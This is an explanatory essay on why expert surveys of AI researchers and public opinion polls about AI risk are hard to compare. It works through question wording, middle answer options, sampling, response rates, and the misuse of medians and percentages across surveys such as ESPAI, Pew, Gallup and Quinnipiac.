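# Why expert and public surveys of AI risk rarely measure the same thing

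## What a survey question about AI risk measures

Surveys about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) come from two traditions. Researchers survey specialists, usually people who publish on AI, and often ask them how likely some outcome is. Pollsters survey the public, and more often ask how people feel about AI or what they want done about it. When journalists, campaigners and officials compare the results, the two groups tend to appear to disagree, with experts hopeful and the public uneasy. How much they really disagree depends on what surveyors asked each group, and surveyors have seldom asked both the same questions.

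One widely reported gap between experts and the public appears in *Public Opinion* (2026), the polling chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The gap "on jobs alone" is 50 percentage points, with 73% of experts positive and 23% of the public. The figures come from two 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, which asked more narrowly what impact AI would have over the next 20 years on *how people do their jobs*. Someone who expects AI to take over the dull half of office work can answer "somewhat positive" and still expect fewer office workers.

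Pew also asked about job losses separately. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, a gap of 25 points. When asked how concerned they were about job loss, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were extremely or very concerned, a gap of 31 points. The gap "on jobs" between the same two groups, in the same pair of surveys, is therefore 50, 25 or 31 points, depending on which question a writer cites.

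Any of these numbers can show a difference in belief only if both groups answered the same question and understood it in the same way. The people who answered must also resemble the groups they represent, and the surveys must date from about the same time, since AI and opinion about it both change quickly. Finally, the writer who reports the number must connect it to the belief that the question was about, which is the mistake in "on jobs alone".

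### Construct, item and instrument

A *construct* is the belief or attitude that a survey's designers want to measure, such as how likely people think a harm is, or how much it worries them. An *item* is a single question with its answer options. The *instrument* is everything the respondent sees, including the question text, any definitions, the order of the questions and the answer options. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from counts of the answers people choose.

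The distinction between item and instrument matters even in Pew's case. In the questionnaires that Pew Research Center (2025) published, the item on how people do their jobs is the same for experts and the public. But only the public first read a sentence describing AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the 50-point gap. Speech recognition is a rather tame example of AI, so if anything the sentence might have nudged the public towards milder answers.

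### Five judgements under one name

"Views on AI risk" can refer to at least five different judgements.

| Judgement | What the respondent decides | A typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | How probable an outcome is | "5%", or "very likely" |
| Worry | How much the prospect troubles them | "Very concerned" |
| Net evaluation | Whether the good outweighs the bad | "Somewhat positive" |
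| Priority | Which harm, or which public issue, comes first | A rank, or one choice from a list |
| Policy preference | What a government or company should do | "Regulate more" |

People's worry about a risk is only loosely connected to how likely they think it is, and several studies have found differences between the two. In 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of AI researchers, asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 1,345 researchers. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A scenario might earn concern because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. The report acknowledges that the answers don't show which, so the 86% can't be treated as a forecast.

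Asking how likely a risk is also differs from asking how high a priority it should be. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 25% may therefore give it the same priority, since both estimates are below that threshold.

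Policy preference also differs from priority, because respondents can favour a rule without giving anything up, whereas ranking issues requires them to place some below others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) draws on polling of both kinds, in which the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks AI low against other issues.

A single sample can show three of the judgements at once. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a 2023 report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, based its main question on a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The report estimated that 58% of US adults supported the statement, that 68% would say they worry at most a little in their daily lives about AI's effects, and that half would put the chance of extinction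 from AI above 15%. A headline writer could use the same poll to support "public backs action on extinction risk", "public unworried about AI" or "public sees high risk of extinction".

A person with consistent views can seem to hold quite different ones depending on which question a survey asks. Suppose an engineer gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, a 70% chance of turning out well for humanity, and a 25% chance of something in between. The engineer is very worried, because a one-in-twenty chance of everybody dying is a far higher risk than anyone would accept when boarding an aeroplane. Asked whether AI's overall impact will be positive or negative, the engineer answers "positive", because that is by far the most likely result. Asked for a top worry, the engineer names misuse, such as fraud or using AI to design a virus, because some misuse seems nearly certain within a few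 years.

Only the answer "positive overall" depends on how the engineer weighs the outcomes. An engineer with the same beliefs who considered how bad each outcome would be, as well as how likely, might decide that a 5% chance of extinction outweighs a 70% chance of prosperity and answer "negative". Questions about overall impact rarely specify how respondents should weigh the outcomes.

Researchers like this engineer are common. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore count as optimists in one summary and as people who take extinction seriously in another.

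### Splitting a gap in two

Suppose a survey puts item A to experts, another survey puts item B to the public, and somebody subtracts one result from the other. Write E(A) for the experts' result on item A, P(B) for the public's result on item B, and so on. Then

E(A) − P(B) = [E(A) − P(A)] + [P(A) − P(B)]

The first bracket is the *same-item gap*, the difference between experts' and the public's answers to an identical item. The second is the *instrument effect*, the change in one group's answers that comes from changing the item. The equation is true by arithmetic, since P(A) is added once and subtracted once. It is useful because it shows which number is missing. Anyone who wants to interpret the reported gap as a disagreement needs to know P(A), which is how the public would have answered the experts' item.

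Suppose 30% of experts choose the worried answer to question A, and 60% of the public choose the worried answer to question B. The reported gap is 30 points. If 40% of the public choose the worried answer when asked question A, then 10 points of the gap are a difference between the groups, and the other 20 come from the change of question.

There is a second route through the same figures, by way of the experts' answers to the public's item:

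E(A) − P(B) = [E(A) − E(B)] + [E(B) − P(B)]

If 55% of experts would choose the worried answer on item B, the split becomes −30 = −25 − 5, and the same-item gap halves. If 70% would, the split becomes −30 = −40 + 10, and the experts are the more worried group on item B. The two routes give the same result only when changing the item moves both groups by the same amount. Otherwise, there is no single true gap, because the gap between the groups depends on the question, and an honest account has to give both figures.

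Usually the experts answered only question A and the public only question B, so we can't separate the effect of the question from the difference between the groups. A split-ballot experiment, which gives different versions of a question to random parts of one sample, measures the effect of the question for that group only. A survey that asks both groups both questions measures the effect of the question in each group and the difference between the groups on each question.

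Pew's pair happens to do this for a comparison that appeared in the press. The Next Web, in *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026), set two numbers next to each other: 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years. Those are different items, one about feelings now and the other an evaluation of the future. The 10% comes from a later Pew survey, but in 2024 Pew had put both items to both groups:

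| | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item A: positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Item B: more excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |

The mismatched gap in the 2024 figures is 56 − 11 = 45 points. Using the public's answers to measure the instrument effect gives 6 points, which leaves a same-item gap of 39. Using the experts' answers gives an instrument effect of 9 and a same-item gap of 36. Comparing different items was careless, but it made little difference because the gap is well over 30 points on either item.

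*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article by Second Raven, cites two 2025 polls of Americans that seem to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found that 10% were more excited than concerned about AI. The results differ by 32 points even though both polls surveyed the public and neither involved experts. Differences between the two samples may explain some of the gap, but the questions differ so much that the samples are unlikely to explain most of it.

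### Who answered, and when

E and P are each results from particular people at a particular time, although the equation represents them as fixed properties of "experts" and "the public". Changing who is surveyed, or when, can move the result as much as changing the wording.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI before the event. The question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, while the median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The paper doesn't claim a tenfold disagreement, and it lists other differences between the surveys: the audience had chosen to attend, the populations differed, the question had gained the qualifier "unimpeded", respondents picked from bands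 where the researchers had typed a number, and more than two years had passed. Comparing the two medians can't show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

How a survey recruits respondents limits which people its results can represent. Researchers draw a *probability sample* at random from a population, so each member has a known chance of selection. Pew, for example, recruits its US panel by randomly sampling home addresses. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up themselves. Pollsters can weight such a panel to match the census on age, sex and education, but it may still differ from the population in other ways, such as enthusiasm for technology.

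A *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on which invitations are counted. Pew Research Center reports a 91% rate for its 2024 survey of the public, counting only the panel members it invited to that survey. The rate falls to 3% when the count includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew had no population list of experts to sample from, so its staff compiled authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, found email addresses for 7,933 of them and got 1,013 completed surveys, about one in eight. ESPAI's rate in 2023 was 15%. Low rates don't prove that a result is wrong, but they can distort it when the people who answer differ in their views on AI risk from those who don't. The bias could go in either direction, because worried people may have more reason to reply, but so may enthusiasts who are frustrated by hearing those worries.

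### Medians and percentages

The most common error in comparing public and expert surveys is to treat the share of people concerned about a risk as if it were an estimate of the risk's probability. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, discussed a poll in which 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction. The median ESPAI respondent put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show that the public is nine times as alarmed as the experts.

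But 46% is a share of people, and 5% is the median probability the researchers gave. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Even if every member of the public put the risk at exactly 5%, anywhere from none to all of them could be concerned, depending on how large a risk has to be to concern each person. The equation above doesn't apply either, because it breaks down the difference between E(A) and P(B), which have to be in the same unit.

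The same set of answers can give very different percentages depending on how it is summarized. On ESPAI's 2023 question about the long-run impact of very advanced AI, the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 57.8% gave them at least a 5% chance. A writer can therefore make researchers sound calm or alarmed by choosing whether to quote the 5% median or the 57.8%.

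A public median can fairly be compared with an expert median if the questions match, but it doesn't show how the public's answers are distributed. Rethink Priorities estimated that the public's median probability of extinction from AI was 15%, but that the most common answer was around 1% and 13% of people would say there was no chance.

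## What the surveys of AI researchers ask

AI Impacts, the Berkeley research organisation that runs ESPAI, posted the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed were all versions of the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% came from questions about broader sets of outcomes, and none of the survey's questions asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity.

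### Who answered, and when

ESPAI defines an expert as anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The survey received 2,778 responses in October 2023, from 15% of those with working addresses. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50, after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate.

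This rule for choosing experts has the advantage that anyone can check it. But it counts a student who was fourth author on one conference paper as an expert, and excludes an economist who has studied automation for thirty years. The respondents know AI research, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that they may have no particular skill at forecasting and no particular knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape how AI affects people.

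The figures are also getting old. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written shortly after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". Unless another year is given, the ESPAI figures below are from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Most of the questionnaire is about when AI will reach various milestones. Four questions are about the worst outcomes, and each respondent saw two of the four.

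All respondents got the first question. It told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

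Later in the survey, AI Impacts asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three versions of the question chosen at random. The cause was future AI advances in one version, human inability to control future advanced AI systems in another, and AI advances within the next 100 years in the third.

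| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

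AI Impacts stresses how consistent these answers are, and the medians are close together, but the answers don't fit together as probabilities should. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways combined. Yet the median was 10% among researchers asked about losing control and 5% among those asked about AI advances in general. The mean was also 3.2 points higher for the control question, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round produced the same medians, though only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions. My best guess at the cause is the usual explanation in research on judgement, that people find a disaster easier to believe in once somebody has described a way it could happen.

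The first question produced the lowest mean probability, 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome, although the same people answered both kinds of question. This is also odd, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would arrive, so the mean should have been the highest. Respondents may have given lower probabilities because they had to divide 100 points among five outcomes instead of entering a single number.

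The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" matters more for how journalists and campaigners should report the result. It covers futures in which people are alive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains in the FAQ that she wanted to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some humans survive. She also lists a result of this choice among the survey's weaknesses: nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that this share is low, since several respondents described outcomes other than extinction in their comments.

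A researcher who answered 5% may have meant 1% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment, or 0% for extinction. Reporting the answer as a "5% risk of extinction" therefore treats an upper limit as an estimate. If a public poll asks only about extinction, comparing the two results will make researchers look more pessimistic than they would if they had answered the poll's question, because their number also includes disempowerment.

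### Questions closer to a poll

ESPAI also includes questions that a pollster might have written, such as how much concern each of the eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, which 79% of respondents said deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. Every scenario got that rating from more than 30% of respondents.

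These answers are percentages of people on a scale of concern, so they at least share a unit with most polls. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares some of them with public polls from 2023. The figures for false information are similar: 86% of the researchers, about 80% of American voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, and 85% in a YouGov poll that asked about misleading deepfakes.

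Concern about job losses was 47% among the researchers, 50% in the YouGov poll and 68% in the Harris poll. The researchers were given by far the most drastic scenario, in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless. The paper suggests that more severe scenarios drew less concern because they seemed less likely. That can't fully explain the results, because Harris asked about "mass unemployment", which sounds worse than YouGov's "replacement of jobs", yet more people were concerned about it.

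Even this question doesn't quite match a poll's, because AI Impacts asked how much concern a scenario *deserves*, while pollsters usually ask people how concerned they *are*. A researcher can judge that deepfakes deserve extreme concern without feeling worried about them.

Of the 671 researchers who answered a further question, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Most researchers in the same survey also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

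### The objections

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. He particularly disliked the instruction to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, an assumption that not every researcher accepts. He said that under this assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

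Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the choice of venues, which leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

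O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objects more generally to treating researchers as experts who can predict AI's effects in probabilities. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says researchers' answers are useful for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. On this view, a survey question that accepts only a percentage makes researchers' perceptions look like forecasts.

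Some critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI's existential risks. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. AI Impacts has published all of its survey questions, so readers can judge them without resolving this dispute.

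### What the reply meets

Grace's reply in the FAQ is mostly about who took part. The concern is that researchers who worry about extinction were more likely to respond than those who don't. She gives three main reasons to doubt this.

The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients might still have recognised the organisers, but in 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of an institute known for its warnings about AI, and each combination got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders.

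Drop-out was also rare. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace considers the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% of people quit early and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm about AI, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

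Together these points refute the claim that worried volunteers produced the 5% median. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that sceptics raised it by staying away. Dietterich doesn't appear in the drop-out figures because he never started the survey, and 85% of the people AI Impacts reached didn't respond. On the question about long-run impact, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. A nine-point difference between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it would not be surprising.

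AI Impacts checked whether groups that responded less often also gave different answers, and found differences that would skew the results in opposite directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also responded less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Neither comparison can show what non-respondents of the same sex and background think.

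An earlier survey suggests how far the median might move. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the six venues much the same question about long-run impact, and 524 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the respondents' median for "extremely bad" as 2%.

Whatever the pattern of non-response, roughly 1,560 published AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This is enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, which is one of Grace's main purposes.

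The reply says much less about the wording, but some of the complaints can be checked against the results. Dietterich objected to an assumption that applies only to the question about long-run impact. The three extinction questions don't include it, and their mean answers were higher. Van Erven wanted a mechanism and a date, and of those three questions, one adds a mechanism and another adds a date. The date made little difference. The mechanism raised the answers when it should have lowered them, which gives some support to his suspicion that respondents weren't estimating anything well defined. Grace answers the charge that the survey primes people to think of doom by pointing out that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction.

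The respondents who had hardly thought about the subject help Grace defend the sample, but they also pose a problem. Someone who can't remember ever considering the social impact of smarter-than-human machines has no settled estimate and has to form one on the spot. These respondents' matching median is good evidence that activists didn't swamp the survey, but it is also what we would expect if they took their answer from the question itself. To separate these explanations, AI Impacts would have to vary the answer format as well as the wording. That would also help test the suspicion that some people write "5%" when they mean a far smaller number.

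Grace calls the survey results rough estimates and argues that governments are acting on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down. Dietterich would prefer to fund careful analysis of each risk. Both could be right, but either way the survey's 5% figure doesn't measure the risk itself.

### Other experts, other questions

Surveys of similar researchers can give very different impressions when the question changes. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked people who publish in computational linguistics whether it was *plausible* that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. That year, most ESPAI respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similar. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% could honestly answer the first question either way,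 depending on whether they consider a 5% chance plausible.

In its 2025 survey, AAAI asked its members a different question: whether scaling up current approaches was likely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the result that 76% of 475 respondents thought this was unlikely. The result reflects the members' views of an engineering strategy and doesn't measure how dangerous they think AI is, since someone can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still fear AGI built another way.

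In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% preferred slower progress. The gap of more than 15 points may not reflect a change in opinion over those three years, because the newer figure includes researchers who favoured stopping development and is specifically about frontier AI.

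It may have, but these two figures can't establish it. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future. The slowest option was "much slower", so nobody could choose to stop. Respondents could also feel better about slower progress without wanting a government to impose it. The November figure combines people who would slow development with people who would stop it, and these groups might disagree sharply about any actual law.

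Other recent surveys use "expert" for people who don't build AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI and its governance in 2035. The results, published after the G7 summit of June 2026, are mostly about power and institutions. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented and that only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Respondents could give that answer without thinking an accident was likely, but the figure could easily be misreported as "70% of experts expect a serious AI accident".

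The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on a 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The question is unusual because it combines an estimate of the risk with a tolerance for it. Someone who expects a 2% chance of catastrophe and would accept 1% lands in the same group as someone who expects 25% and would accept 20%.

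MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study in June in which researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to prioritize AI risks and to say who is most vulnerable and who should be responsible for dealing with them. A newspaper could accurately attribute any of these surveys' results to "AI experts", but those experts would be machine-learning authors in one story and diplomats or security officials in the next. Only the respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment.

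## What the public polls ask, and how closely the questions match

Pollsters have asked the American public far more questions about AI than anyone has asked researchers, and the public's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9% of US adults were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports a survey from a few days earlier in which 48% agreed that they were excited about AI's possibilities and 61% said they were anxious. Both surveys can be right, because Pew made people weigh their excitement against their concern, while Verasight asked about excitement and anxiety separately.

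### Five surveys, five questions

In November, Max Roser, the founder of the statistics website Our World in Data, compared five recent US surveys that asked about AI in different ways, to see whether such differences change the overall picture (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). Roser used only probability samples, because polls of opt-in panels can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll the article cites, one in five Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew repeated the question with its own randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

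Besides Pew's survey, the comparison includes Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University; the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and an October survey by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | No opinion |
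| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June | Whether more AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, or the reverse | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more good than harm, or the reverse | 39% | 52% | 9% | – |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more good than harm in their day-to-day life, or the reverse | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 11% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Whether AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be positive or negative | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |

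Ipsos had people rate AI as a good or bad thing for society, and 17% chose "extremely bad" while 2% chose "extremely good".

Roser's main finding is that negative views lead in all five surveys. The smallest lead in the table is 21 points, far more than sampling error could produce. The size of the lead is much less certain, because negative answers outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

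Even the same people answer the same question somewhat differently a few months later. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, in early spring and again in summer. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the US was 0.64, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers. The national share of negative answers only fell from 42% to 39%, because most individual changes cancelled out.

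Roser also uses Pew's question to show a change over time, with concerned Americans outnumbering excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Pew changed the wording after the 2021 survey, which had referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and begun with a short definition of them. But the new wording can't explain much of the shift. The share more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 with the old wording and 38% in December 2022 with the new one. It then rose to 52% by August 2023, with no change in wording, and has stayed at 50–52% since.

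### What a middle option does

Of the five surveys, Gallup's and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) have the most similar questions. Both asked whether AI does more good or more harm, although Quinnipiac specified people's day-to-day lives. Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer, and Quinnipiac did not.

When the question included a middle answer, the share saying "more good" was 25 points lower, the share saying "more harm" was 16 points lower, and almost no one lacked an opinion, compared with 11% when it didn't. These differences add up to the 52% who chose Gallup's middle answer. If the two samples held similar views, about three-quarters of the people who say "more good" when they have to pick a side would rather say "equal", compared with under a third of those who say "more harm". That would fit with how mild most enthusiasm for AI is. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 6% were very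 excited about AI and 38% were very concerned.

A middle option doesn't always change the ratio of positive to negative answers. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 57% said that AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite, almost exactly Quinnipiac's split. In the same poll, 46% had a negative view of AI, 26% had a favourable one and 28% had neither. The positive share was 8 points lower than on the first question and the negative share 11 points lower, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

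The difference may come from the wording of the middle answer. Pew, Gallup and Annenberg all offered some version of "equally good and bad", and 35–52% of respondents chose it. Other pollsters offer "neither" or "neutral", which fewer people choose. 14% chose this kind of answer when Napolitan News Service (2025) asked whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America, and 17% did when YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on society. Someone who expects AI to both cure diseases and wreck the job market can answer "equally" without being neutral.

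Two polls from June 2026 show how the wording of the middle option can affect a headline figure. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, with "totally neutral" in the middle. The neutral option drew 19%, about half the share who chose "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's poll. Another 56% were more concerned, close to Pew's figure, and 18% were more excited, twice Pew's figure. The middle option probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the institute used opt-in panels and Pew didn't, and the institute's scale also let people say they were only "somewhat" excited.

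Quinnipiac avoided the problem in March by asking about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of respondents were at least somewhat excited about AI and 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. A reader who knew only Pew's result might wrongly conclude that nine in ten Americans feel no excitement about AI.

### When the question is narrower

Americans are often positive about particular uses of AI, so "No matter how you ask" is too strong a title for Roser's finding, which is about broad questions. Annenberg, one of the five sources, also asked about AI's impact on medical research and discoveries, and 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 45% agreed that AI's use in science and technology would improve the average person's life, and 35% agreed it would make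 life worse.

People are also less negative about AI in their own lives than in society. YouGov found that 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 31% expected them to be positive. For their own lives, 28% expected negative effects and 31% positive ones, a gap smaller than the margin of error of almost 4 points. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a Fox News poll, where 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. When Napolitan News Service gave ChatGPT as its example, voters split 41% to 40% in favour, after being clearly positive five months earlier.

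Roser's claim is defensible if it means that more Americans are negative than positive when pollsters ask about AI as a whole. The scope of the question still matters when comparing the public with experts, because an expert survey about AI in medicine and a public poll about AI in general would show a gap even if the two groups agreed about everything.

Predictions about jobs vary less with the wording. In YouGov's poll, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 70% in Quinnipiac's, 71% in Pew's and 79% in Gallup's, even though Pew asked about the next 20 years, Gallup about the next 10, and the other two gave no period. YouGov's figure is the lowest partly because 18% of its respondents said they weren't sure. The 15-point range is still wide, but it is small next to the range for excitement, since respondents can disagree much more easily about the meaning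 of "excited" than of "fewer jobs".

### Questions about human survival

Results vary more on whether AI could wipe out humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports the result of a Yahoo News poll that YouGov ran, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll that Public First ran for Politico. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The fifth result is from the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

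| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | How concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% somewhat or very concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
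| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Two of these polls asked how concerned people were, and their results are 28 points apart. One likely reason is that YouGov asked about AI that *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that *could potentially threaten* it, which is much easier to worry about. YouGov also offered "not sure", which 18% chose. That can't account for the whole gap, because even if all of them had been concerned, YouGov's figure would reach only 63%, still 10 points below Quinnipiac's.

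News may have mattered too. In the second week of September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning. According to SmarterArticles, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But the public's general view of AI had not worsened by the time of Quinnipiac's new poll in September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life, compared with 55% in March. Fear of extinction could still have risen, but the lack of change on that question makes the news a less convincing explanation for a difference of 28 points.

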